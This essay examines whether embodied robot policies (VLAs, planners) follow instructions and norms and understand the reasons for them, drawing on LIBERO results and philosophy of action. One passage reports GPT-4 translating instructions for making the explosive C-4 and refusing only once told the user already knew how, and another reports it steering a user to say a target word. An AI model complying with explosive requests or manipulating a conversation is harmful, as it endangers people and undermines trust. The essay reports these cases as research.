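# Embodied agents, verbal instructions and changing norms: do they adapt, and do they understand the reasons for what they do?

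## How an embodied agent turns words and images into action

An embodied agent is a robot, or a character in a simulated world, that perceives a scene and acts in it. According to *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), such an agent must understand its surroundings and also take actions that directly affect them. Many embodied agents now take orders in ordinary language, but it is often unclear how much the words affect what they do. A robot may carry out a request because of the request, or because the objects in front of it have always gone with that movement. It may or may not adjust when the request changes, or when it moves to a household with other rules. Even an agent that adjusts correctly could do so without understanding why its actions are right.

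A kitchen example shows how these possibilities differ. A team trains a robot to put a bowl on the stove, always in the same kitchen. One day the owner is about to light the stove when she notices that the bowl is plastic, so she tells the robot to put it in the drawer. While the robot is on its way, a child reaches into the drawer, and she tells the robot to stop. Later the robot works in a second house, where a lodger keeps his letters in the drawer and nobody else opens it.

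The robot's behaviour might depend on four things. The sight of the bowl next to the stove is a visual cue. If the robot heads for the stove whenever it sees this, whatever anyone tells it, the cue alone is driving its behaviour. The owner's sentence is an instruction, words that specify what the agent is to do. The lodger's claim on the drawer is a norm, a shared expectation about which physically possible actions are allowed, so the robot shouldn't open the drawer even though it can. Other people usually uphold norms by their reactions. The instruction and the norm each have a rationale, the consideration that makes an action right in the situation. Here, the rationales are that plastic melts on a lit stove and that letters are private.

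An instruction and the reason for it usually lead to the same movement, so we can tell which one a robot is following only when the situation changes. If the drawer jams, a robot that responds only to the instruction will keep tugging or give up, perhaps leaving the bowl beside the burner, while one that responds to the reason could put the bowl on any cool surface. If the lodger himself asks for his bowl to go in his drawer, a bare rule against opening the drawer would forbid this, even though it is consistent with the rule's purpose.

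### From hand-built route followers to learned policies

In robotics, a policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it perceives and what it is told. Today it is usually a trained network. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, write it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given an observation o and an instruction l. If the instruction changes from "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl in the drawer" while the camera image stays the same, and the probabilities don't change, then the policy amounts to π(a | o) and the instruction has no effect. This can happen even though the notation includes l and the network receives both inputs.

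Early instruction followers mostly avoided the problem because their builders specified by hand how words led to actions. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) presented MARCO, a program that followed written directions through virtual buildings. It converted each clause into a simple action and a condition for ending it. Four actions sufficed for many routes: turn, travel, verify a view, and declare the goal reached. It converted "turn to face the green hallway" into a turn that ends when a green path lies ahead. Its grammar labelled "to face the green hallway" as a purpose, but MARCO could use a purpose for little more than deciding when to stop. Six people wrote 786 sets of directions for three environments. Thirty-six other people who followed them reached the destination on 69% of trials, and MARCO did so on 61%. MARCO could infer steps that the directions left out,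 which earlier route followers, such as the GRACE system of 2003, did not do. With that ability switched off, its success rate fell to 28%. The comparison with people somewhat favours MARCO, because it received each view as a list of symbols rather than an image, and the evaluation did not test its sentence parser.

Learned policies replaced the hand-made path from words and images to action with a network that learns the connection from examples. Some, including Octo, combine pretrained language or image components with new ones and are trained to make the parts work together. Others, including RT-2, are whole models already trained on images and text from the internet, then fine-tuned to output robot movements. The second approach lets a robot respond to words and objects that nobody programmed it to handle. But nobody can identify where in the network "drawer" becomes a movement towards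 the drawer, so experiments are needed to find out whether the words affect what the robot does.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

A policy like RT-2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). It builds on a pretrained image-and-text model, takes camera images and an instruction as input, and outputs robot movements. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes VLAs from the underlying image-and-text models, which output only text or similar results.

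*OpenVLA* (2024) describes how one open model was built. The model receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a sentence. Two vision encoders turn the picture into a series of vectors, one for each small patch, and a small network called the projector maps these into the space in which a language model represents text. The language model, which has seven billion parameters, then processes the image patches and pieces of text, both called tokens, as one sequence. This pretrained core, called the backbone, contains whatever the robot has learned from the internet about stoves, plastic or privacy.

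The remaining step is to make a model built to produce words produce movements. OpenVLA represents each action as seven numbers, divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and assigns each bin a token, replacing the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. The model then predicts movements the way it would predict the next word, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

Newer VLAs often output a sequence of movements at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes up to four camera views with some recent history, the positions of the robot's joints, and text. A smaller network attached to the backbone, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a chunk of 50 future movements. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 of these before a new chunk takes over. At 50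 commands a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. So when the owner calls "stop", the arm may keep moving for a moment, plus the computation time, however well the policy uses language. Chunking doesn't explain the failure if the robot still puts the bowl in the drawer several seconds later.

Text also makes up a small share of the input. Fang and colleagues point out that an instruction contributes dozens of tokens and the images hundreds or thousands, and they see a risk that the words will have little influence. The words can still matter, though, because a single token can change everything a language model outputs if the model has been trained to respond to it that way.

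### Planners that leave the movements to another model

In many robots, one model, the planner, chooses high-level steps in words or symbols, and a second, lower-level policy controls the movements. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a current Google model that converses with people, plans tasks of several steps and leaves motor execution to a vision-language-action model (VLA). According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the planner takes text, images, video and audio as input but outputs only text, so it cannot move the robot directly. In the previous generation, the planner sent the VLA a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025).

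π0.7 works in a similar way when a high-level policy turns "clean the kitchen" into "open the fridge door" and then into whatever comes next. A person can take over that role and coach the robot step by step. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, introduced in November, is a "world action model", a type of policy meant to anticipate how its actions will change the scene. AI agents can call it through a programming interface to run skills in sequence and recover from errors.

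The division between planner and VLA matters a good deal to whether a robot understands the reasons for its actions. A planner might take into account that the drawer is the lodger's, and why that matters, and choose the shelf instead. The VLA then receives only the instruction "put the bowl on the shelf", which omits the reason because the VLA doesn't need it to act. The planner's sound choice also makes no difference if the VLA goes to the stove anyway. So a planner's good answers about kitchens are evidence about the planner, but the robot's behaviour also depends on whether the VLA follows the planner's instructions.

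### Why the scene can stand in for the words

Developers train most VLAs by a form of imitation called behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images, joint positions and movements at each moment, and someone labels the recording with a sentence. Training then adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the person's movements (a), given what the robot observed (o) and the sentence (l). It does this by maximising the average of log π(a | o, l) over the recordings. Training OpenVLA took 27 passes through 970,000 recordings.

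The person controlling the robot presumably knew why the bowl should go on the stove, but the recording doesn't include the reason. Even π0.7, whose developers enriched the text accompanying each recording, has fields for the task, the current subtask, the speed, the quality of execution and any mistakes, but none for the reason behind the task. If such a policy understands reasons at all, that understanding would have to come mainly from its backbone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LangForce* that fine-tuning on narrow robot data can make a backbone lose general abilities.

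Imitation doesn't force the policy to use the instruction either. Operators tend to repeat one task many times in one fixed scene. Many tasks are feasible there, but as Fang and colleagues note, the recordings cover only a few of them. Lian and colleagues show what follows with Bayes' rule. In the notation used above,

π(a | o, l) = p(a | o) × p(l | a, o) / p(l | o).

The first factor is the probability of a movement given the picture alone, and the fraction adjusts that probability for the words. Suppose every recording from the kitchen carries the label "put the bowl on the stove". The label is then certain from the picture, whatever the movement, so the fraction equals 1 and the policy reduces to p(a | o). Now suppose that half of the recordings begin from the same view but go to the drawer. For the drawer instruction, p(l | o) is one half. If a movement occurs only in the drawer recordings,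 p(l | a, o) is 1, so the fraction is 2 and the instruction doubles the movement's probability. If a movement occurs only in the stove recordings, the fraction is 0 and the instruction rules it out.

Lian and colleagues also state the point as a bound, I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o). Given the picture, the words and movements cannot share more information than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If the picture fully determines the instruction, the recordings contain no further information about how the movements depend on the words. This limit applies to the data, so a policy whose backbone already connects words with objects might still use the words. But a policy that ignores the words fits such recordings just as well, so training does not correct it. A feature of the scene that a policy uses in place of the instruction is called a visual shortcut.

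Adding a second task to the same kitchen helps less than one might hope. Each recording has many frames but only one instruction, and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) assumes that in most frames the image nearly determines the instruction. Once the arm is above the drawer with the bowl, the task is obvious. The words are therefore informative mostly in the opening frames. Ordinary recordings also never show the arm above the drawer when the instruction is to use the stove, so if an owner changes her mind halfway through, the policy has probably been trained on no examples of that situation.

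Pooling recordings from many laboratories doesn't automatically solve this, because each laboratory has its own cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) work out the simplest case, in which two collections share no tasks or camera viewpoints, and task and viewpoint are independent within each collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between task and viewpoint across the pooled data is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variety (entropy, in bits) of tasks plus that of viewpoints, summed over the two collections. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the viewpoint completely identifies the task. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the correlation falls to 0.25. They also fine-tuned a real robot's policy on two instructions, each recorded from a different viewpoint.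 When given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

Tests that change the instruction but keep the scene the same can measure how often shortcuts override instructions. OpenVLA's developers saw a hint of this problem while choosing a backbone. Two candidates performed about equally well in scenes with one object, but one beat the other by an average of 35 percentage points across five tasks in which the robot had to pick the object named in the instruction from among several.

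### LIBERO, the standard tabletop test

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Each task comes with an instruction and 50 demonstrations that experts recorded by steering the simulated arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced the set in *LIBERO* (2023) to study whether a robot can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Other researchers have since widely used it to fine-tune and compare VLAs.

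The tasks are grouped into suites by what varies between them. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction identifies one by its location. In LIBERO-Object, the requested object differs in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and changes only the goal. These three suites have ten tasks each. The remaining hundred tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and researchers usually report results for the ten longest separately, as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

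LIBERO-Goal comes closest to the kitchen example. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists the suite's ten instructions, which include "Put the bowl on the stove" and "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". If the ten are equally common, the opening picture leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, so a policy has to use the words to do well. According to Lian and colleagues, each scene in the Spatial, Object and Long suites goes with a single task. A policy could in principle succeed in those suites from the pictures alone.

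A policy can use an instruction to select the right behaviour without using what the instruction means. Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions in LIBERO-Long with strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the policy learned. Their explanation is that the sentences worked as labels for distinguishing the tasks. These policies were small and received each sentence as a single precomputed vector, so the result may not carry over to VLAs, whose backbones process the sentence word by word.

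Two features of LIBERO limit what a high score can show. The standard tests use the same tasks as the demonstrations, as Fang and colleagues point out, so they don't test whether the robot can do a feasible task that nobody has shown it in that scene. The simulator also measures success by the state of the objects. For the bowl and the drawer, it checks that the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it, and a robot would meet those conditions just as well in the lodger's house.

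## What it would mean to understand the reason for an action

Checking in a simulator that a bowl is in an open drawer does not show why the robot put it there. Philosophers, thinking mostly of people, have long asked what makes a movement something done for a reason. They disagree about whether the reason has to cause the movement, how far behaviour has to change when the reasons change, and whether observing behaviour could ever be enough to decide if something was done for a reason. Each disagreement affects what a test of a robot can show.

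### Having a reason and acting for it

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting rather than only a cause. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains that she was startled has given a cause, but she had no reason for doing it. The question also fails to apply if she didn't know she was doing it. It does apply if she answers "for no particular reason", although Anscombe argued that intentional action wouldn't exist if nobody ever had any other answer. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question that one person can ask another.

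The same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Anscombe's example is a man at a pump who moves his arm, works the pump, refills a house's water supply and thereby poisons the people inside. Each of these can answer "Why?" about the one before it. But if he knows about the poison and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job, his reply isn't the kind of answer that makes an action intentional, so the poisoning isn't part of what he intends. Anscombe then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. A robot that stores a bowl in the lodger's drawer raises the same problem. It moves its gripper, opens the drawer, puts away the bowl and exposes the letters, and somebody has to work out which of these it did for a reason.

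Instructions are a hard case for this account. Anscombe noted that "I put it down because he told me to" can lie on the border between a cause and a reason. A command may affect someone much as a sudden noise does, or she may take it into account. The same uncertainty applies to a robot that does what its owner says.

Anscombe also held that a person does P in order that Q only if the person treats "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. Suppose a robot is carrying a plastic bowl to a drawer to keep it from melting, and then learns that the drawer sits above a hot oven. If the robot accepts that the bowl will melt there and still carries it to the drawer, keeping the bowl from melting was not its purpose.

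Donald Davidson, in a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), analysed a reason for an action as a pair of states. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a principle or a sense of duty. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. He also alerts a prowler. This is the same action under another description, but his reason doesn't explain why he alerted the prowler. The belief need not be true. If the owner is wrong and the bowl is really ceramic, the danger of melting can still be the reason for moving it.

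Davidson objected to accounts that stop there, because someone can have a good reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. He argued that a reason explains an action only if it also caused it. A kitchen robot's planner, for example, might represent both that plastic melts and that the stove is about to be lit, while its lower-level policy moves bowls to the drawer whenever anyone speaks. The robot would then have a reason to move a plastic bowl and would move it, but it would have moved a steel bowl too.

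Anscombe rejected this. She held that a motive is not a cause, and that setting out someone's practical reasoning shows how descriptions of the action are ordered, whatever went on in the person's mind. On her view, an investigator who knows how the robot's answers to "Why?" fit its conduct has no further process to look for. Davidson replied to such views with the example of a driver who raises his arm at a turning. We can describe the movement as signalling and point out that he knew he ought to signal, but we still haven't said why he raised his arm. This reply seems right for robots, because their makers can train a model to produce explanations separately from training it to move. In that case, an explanation that fits the movement is weak evidence that any of the reasons it gives produced the movement.

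Causation isn't enough to show that an agent acted for a reason either. Davidson's 1963 essay anticipated a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he conceded in his introduction that he never found one. In his best-known problem case, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go for that reason. Likewise, the word "plastic" in a robot's internal text might happen to make its gripper open over the sink. The text would have caused the bowl to end up safe, but not by serving as the robot's reason for releasing it.

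### Intention as a counterfactual

Neither philosopher gives experimenters a procedure. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offered one by defining intention through what an agent would do if it could have the outcome anyway. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome o by doing an action a if an alternative action a′ would be just as good for the agent were a′ also certain to cause o. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

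We can apply this to the kitchen robot with made-up numbers. The bowl is on the stove, which the owner is about to light, and she has told the robot to put the bowl in the drawer. Suppose an intact bowl is worth 10 to the robot and carrying it subtracts 1. Moving the bowl is then worth 9, and leaving it to break is worth 0. If the bowl were certain to survive on the stove, leaving it would be worth 10, which is at least as good as moving it, so this robot intends to save the bowl.

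For another robot, the 10 depends only on whether the bowl is where the owner said to put it. Moving the bowl is again worth 9, but leaving it would be worth 0 even if it were certain to survive on the stove, so this robot doesn't intend to save it. The two robots make the same movements unless somebody decides not to light the stove.

The two robots respond the same way to some interventions. Both intend the bowl to be in the drawer, one as a means and the other as an end, because the definition also counts the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended. If the owner puts the bowl in the drawer herself, neither robot has anything left to do. To find out whether a robot responds to the instruction or to the reason for it, a tester has to make the bowl safe somewhere other than the drawer.

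Agents often have several reasons at once, which complicates the test. Suppose the robot values the bowl's survival and the owner's satisfaction at 4 each, and carrying the bowl still subtracts 1. Moving the bowl is then worth 7. If leaving it on the stove guaranteed only one of these outcomes, leaving it would be worth 4, so the robot would still move it. Leaving it is better, at 8, only if both outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, provided no smaller part of the set does. So a robot that keeps putting the bowl away after the stove is off may still care about melting, and may also care about doing as the owner asked.

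Their full definition replaces actions with policies and takes chance into account. A "setting" fixes everything random, such as whether the gas supply is working that day. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y a set of settings in which to hold its outcome fixed. For the variables in O, these settings include e.
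2. For some alternative policy π̂ that the agent could have followed, E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U′]. Here U is total utility, and U′ is total utility when each variable in Y takes, in its chosen settings, the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of Y, or of any of the sets of settings, satisfies the inequality.

The expectations are based on the agent's own model of the world, so its beliefs matter, as they do for Davidson. The third condition excludes side effects and luck. If the gas has failed, the bowl will survive whatever the robot does, so the robot doesn't intentionally save it. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner allowed agents to intend things they could not influence.

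Nobody can directly observe a trained robot's utility function, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural definition of intention. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it adopts a different policy once an experimenter fixes that outcome, again with a minimal set of variables and settings. They proved that this definition agrees with the subjective one if the agent maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

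An experiment with a game called CoinRun illustrates the behavioural test. Researchers trained an agent in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course to collect them. A robot that has only ever seen the bowl go to the stove is in much the same position as the first agent.

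The test can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have helped the model recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to hold fixed. The problem is worse for robots, because switching off a burner also changes the camera image. A policy that reacts to the burner's glow will pass the test even if the bowl has no influence on its behaviour.

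In another of their demonstrations, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. The "apple" case is a useful control because it is a similar change that leaves the reason for steering in place. Without it, general sensitivity to what the user says could be mistaken for intention.

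### How much responsiveness is enough

Ward and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to direct intent, which excludes side effects that an agent foresees but doesn't want. The robot that opens the lodger's drawer to store a bowl doesn't intend to expose his letters, just as the man at the pump didn't intend to poison anyone. But the robot has still ignored a reason not to open the drawer. An account used to judge whether a robot respects norms has to cover the reasons that should have stopped it as well as the reasons it acted on.

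John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed such an account to explain when people are morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book from 1998, they start from the idea that a person has the control needed for responsibility if the action comes from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism. Reasons-responsiveness is the disposition to act differently when the reasons for and against an action differ. Whether an agent has it depends on what the same mechanism would do in other situations, so a test of a robot has to keep the trained network fixed. If engineers retrain the robot between two houses, its improved behaviour in the second doesn't show that the original network was reasons-responsive, because the engineers changed it.

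It is hard to say how many other situations the agent has to get right. Strong responsiveness requires it to act differently whenever there is sufficient reason to. Most people fail that standard, since they sometimes see what they ought to do and don't do it. Weak responsiveness requires it to act differently in only one possible situation, and *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why this is too little. A shoplifter who would have held back for some reason passes the weak test, yet intuitively that doesn't make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. A robot would show such a pattern if it kept plastic bowls off a lit stove only on Tuesdays, or if it stopped closing a drawer when one hand was inside but not when two were.

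Their solution divides the disposition in two. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and it must follow a regular, intelligible pattern. Reactivity is the capacity to act on those reasons, and a single case of it is enough. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would leave his house only for something as drastic as a fire. Because he would react to that one reason, their theory implies that he is responsible for staying at home, which seems wrong. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* responds by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons for acting.

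The distinction between receptivity and reactivity fits robots with a separate planner well. The planner may recognise that the drawer is private while the VLA opens it anyway, which makes the robot receptive in one component but unreactive as a whole. Mele's case is also a reason for caution about emergency stops. If a robot halts for a child's hand but for no other consideration, the stop shows that it reacts to one overwhelming reason but is little evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

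### Following a rule and knowing its point

A robot could conform to a norm without treating it as one. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what separates a group that has a rule from a group that merely has a habit. He was arguing against the theory, described in his chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, that law rests on a habit of obedience to a sovereign. In another chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he concluded that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats can produce the idea of a rule.

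Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* distinguishes a social rule from a shared habit. Members of a group with a rule criticise people who break it and regard that criticism as legitimate. They also treat the behaviour as a common standard, whereas people who share a habit need not even notice that they share it. Hart calls this attitude of acceptance the internal point of view. A driver who takes it sees a red light as a reason to stop, while someone without it may see the light only as a sign that other cars will stop.

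Shapiro stresses that taking part in a practice isn't enough for the internal point of view. A "bad man" who obeys the law solely to avoid punishment lives under it like everyone else but doesn't accept its rules. A robot that has learned to leave the drawer shut because opening it brought reprimands could be like him, in which case it would open the drawer when nobody was watching. But if it still leaves the drawer shut when alone, it may only have formed a habit. A tester would have to look at other conduct for evidence that the robot accepts the rule as a standard, such as whether it treats its own lapse as a mistake to put right.

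A model can describe a norm correctly without accepting it. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart contrasted "It is the law that …" with an observer's report that people in England recognise something as law. A planner's output "people in this house object when anyone opens that drawer" is like the observer's report, and it does not show whether the norm guides the robot.

A person can fully accept a rule without understanding the reason for it. Hart held that people may accept rules out of self-interest, out of tradition or just because they want to do as others do. A visitor who takes off his hat in church, and reproaches those who don't, may have no idea why the rule exists. If so, he won't know what to do in a case that the rule's wording doesn't cover.

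In the philosopher Alison Hills's 2016 account, understanding why something is so requires more than a correct belief about the reason. It also requires a grasp of how the reason and the conclusion are related, which consists of several abilities. People who have this grasp can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do these things in similar cases that nobody has explained to them.

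Suppose a planner has stored the sentence "Don't open the drawer, because the lodger's letters are private." It could repeat this explanation from rote learning alone. If it understood the reason, it should also conclude that the lodger's diary on the kitchen table is off limits, and that the drawer is no longer private once the lodger has emptied it and offered it for general use. The second inference matters as much as the first, because a planner that treated everything belonging to the lodger as off limits would correctly leave the diary alone but wrongly avoid the emptied drawer.

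Some philosophers doubt that such understanding differs from knowledge. They argue that knowing anything already requires abilities like these. Morita replies that a person needs some cognitive abilities to know a proposition but gains no new ones merely by knowing it, whereas coming to understand why something is so does bring new abilities. This dispute matters little for testing robots, because both sides can accept that someone who only repeats an explanation will fail on new cases.

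Hills's account concerns thought, but a robot also has to act. A planner could have all of these abilities when it answers questions and still fail to use them when it chooses its next step.

### Whether behaviour could ever be enough

On all of these accounts, a sceptic can accept that the robot behaves correctly and still deny that it understands anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that, past a certain point, there is no further fact for the sceptic to deny. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics, while one taking the design stance uses what it was built to do. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held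 that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour across a wide range of situations, the system really has beliefs and desires.

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the kitchen robot would assume that it wants to keep the bowl intact and believes the stove is about to be lit. She would predict that it will use the shelf if the drawer jams and leave the bowl where it is if the stove stays off. Someone who knew only that the robot had always moved bowls to the drawer would predict neither. On Dennett's view, for the robot to have the purpose of protecting the bowl is just for these predictions to succeed. A robot that relied on a visual shortcut would seem purposeful in its training kitchen, but not once the situation changed.

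John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is the classic argument on the other side. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols.

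One popular reply was that the room lacks contact with the world. On this view, the computer's symbols would acquire meaning if it were inside a robot that had a camera and arms and could move about and handle things. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, since it adds to the program a causal connection with the world. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he does what he did before, with no idea that he is looking at a bowl or reaching for a drawer.

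The description closely fits a VLA. Given enough time, a person could do by hand every calculation OpenVLA uses to turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement, without learning that the calculations had anything to do with a kitchen.

The usual response is that the man is only a part of the system, and nobody expects a part to understand what the whole does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't know Chinese. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, don't accept that his ignorance proves the system lacks understanding. Sekatskaya (2026) takes the functionalist position on language models in *Against Coercion*. She argues that critics who call them "stochastic parrots" confuse the training objective, predicting the next token, with the mechanism the model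 develops to achieve it. If that mechanism is an internal model of the world's causal structure, and its states play the role that concepts play in people, then by functionalist standards the system understands those concepts. She cites research that found such states in language models and showed that they influence the output.

Her argument gives a good reason to look inside the models. It can't persuade someone who shares Searle's view that the right causal roles aren't sufficient for understanding, and no experiment on a robot will decide between the two views. But experiments can establish whether a robot's conduct depends on the reasons for it in the way a person's does, and that has practical consequences for the owner and the lodger whichever philosopher is right.

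Even this more modest aim faces the objection that a large enough stock of habits will pass any finite list of tests. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and answers by looking up the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. An embodied version would store a movement for every sequence of images and words. It would leave the bowl when the stove was off, use the shelf when the drawer jammed, and respect the diary, each time because it had an entry for exactly that case.

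This is logically correct, and it shows that behaviour alone can't prove how a robot arrives at its actions. How much this matters in practice depends on how many responses the robot would have to store. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen (is the stove lit, is the bowl plastic, does the drawer belong to the lodger) can combine in 1,048,576 ways. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 recordings, too few to include one for each combination, and real kitchens vary in far more than twenty ways. A policy that acts correctly in combinations its training never included must be doing something more general than looking them up.

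That more general thing might still be a small set of broad habits, such as keeping soft-looking objects away from anything that glows. The reply from numbers therefore works only if the tester chooses cases where such habits give the wrong answer, and knows enough about the training data to be sure the cases are new. The makers of many models don't publish that information.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, answers the sceptic differently, arguing that a machine acts, rather than merely behaves, if we can reasonably explain what it does both by its mechanism and by reasons the machine itself gives. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The reasons don't have to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the behaviour. Hooker sees this as an improvement on a 2003 argument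 of Dennett's, which he takes to imply that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when it is too complex to explain mechanically. For Hooker, a robot could be an agent even if an engineer could predict its every movement.

Hooker's example is a household robot that doesn't do the dishes. When asked why, it says that rust is forming in its joints and that water would make it worse. When asked how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to stay away from water until he could apply a coating. Hooker argues that if the robot's owner can routinely have conversations like this with it, she can rationally regard it as an agent. The robot doesn't need feelings for this, as long as it responds to reasons.

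Hooker also argues that people who drive or brush their teeth without deliberating remain agents as long as they choose when to start. By the same standard, running through a fixed sequence of arm movements doesn't rule out that a robot is acting for a reason. This supports the case for a robot whose planner selects a skill and whose VLA carries it out from habit, but not if the planner's selections also come from a stored list.

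Hooker's criterion has the weakness Davidson identified. A language model can fluently explain that the robot skipped the dishes because of rust, whether or not rust had anything to do with it, and follow-up questions will often produce more of the same. Hooker's requirement that the explanation be reasonable gives some protection, because an owner who learned that the robot also skipped the dishes when its joints were sound would have grounds to reject it. But she couldn't learn that from the conversation alone. She would have to watch what the robot does when the rust is gone.

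Sekatskaya claims that current language models already show some weak reasons-responsiveness, because they set their own subgoals and weigh honesty against helpfulness and harm as the situation requires. That is plausible, but weak responsiveness is a low standard, as the shoplifter example shows. Her evidence also comes from models that write text, and she observes that a language model, unlike an animal, can reason deeply without acting. A robot made by connecting such a model to an arm has the same gap between reasoning and acting.

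### Four signs a test can look for

These accounts yield four signs that an agent acts for a reason or understands it. Each one can be present without the others.

1. **The action stops when its reason no longer holds.** The owner decides not to light the stove and doesn't mind where the bowl is, so the robot leaves it alone. This sign belongs to Ward and colleagues, whose definition turns on what happens when the outcome is already certain, and it is one form of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza describe. Experiments that make a goal worthless, or raise its cost, look for it. A positive result leaves open whether the robot responded to the reason or to a visible cue that changed with it. A negative one may mean only that the robot had a second reason.

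2. **The agent chooses another means when the usual one no longer serves the purpose.** The drawer jams, or turns out to sit above a hot oven, and the robot puts the bowl on a cool shelf. Anscombe's condition on doing one thing in order that another should happen requires the robot to give up the drawer, and Dennett's intentional stance predicts the shelf. The purpose could still be a narrow one, since a robot might protect the bowl by putting it somewhere that breaks a norm. Developers also train robots to recover from common failures, so the switch to the shelf may itself be a learned routine.

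3. **The agent extends a rule correctly to a new case.** It leaves the diary on the table closed, and it opens the drawer when the lodger asks for his own bowl to go in there. This is the ability at the centre of Hills's account. The cases have to include some where the rule's wording applies and its point doesn't, or general caution will pass for understanding. Success doesn't show that the agent accepts the rule as a standard in Hart's sense, and if the test consists of written questions, it doesn't show that the robot would act on its answers.

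4. **The stated reason is the operative one.** The robot explains that it moved the bowl because plastic melts, and that consideration did in fact produce the movement. Davidson's argument makes this essential, and Hooker's criterion is only as good as the evidence for it. Researchers can look for it by altering the stated reasoning and watching whether the action changes. Even then, the words may have affected the movement by a route as accidental as the climber's loosened grip. An operative reason can also be a bad one, and a robot that states no reasons at all may still be acting for some.

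## Benchmark scores and developers' own tests of instruction following

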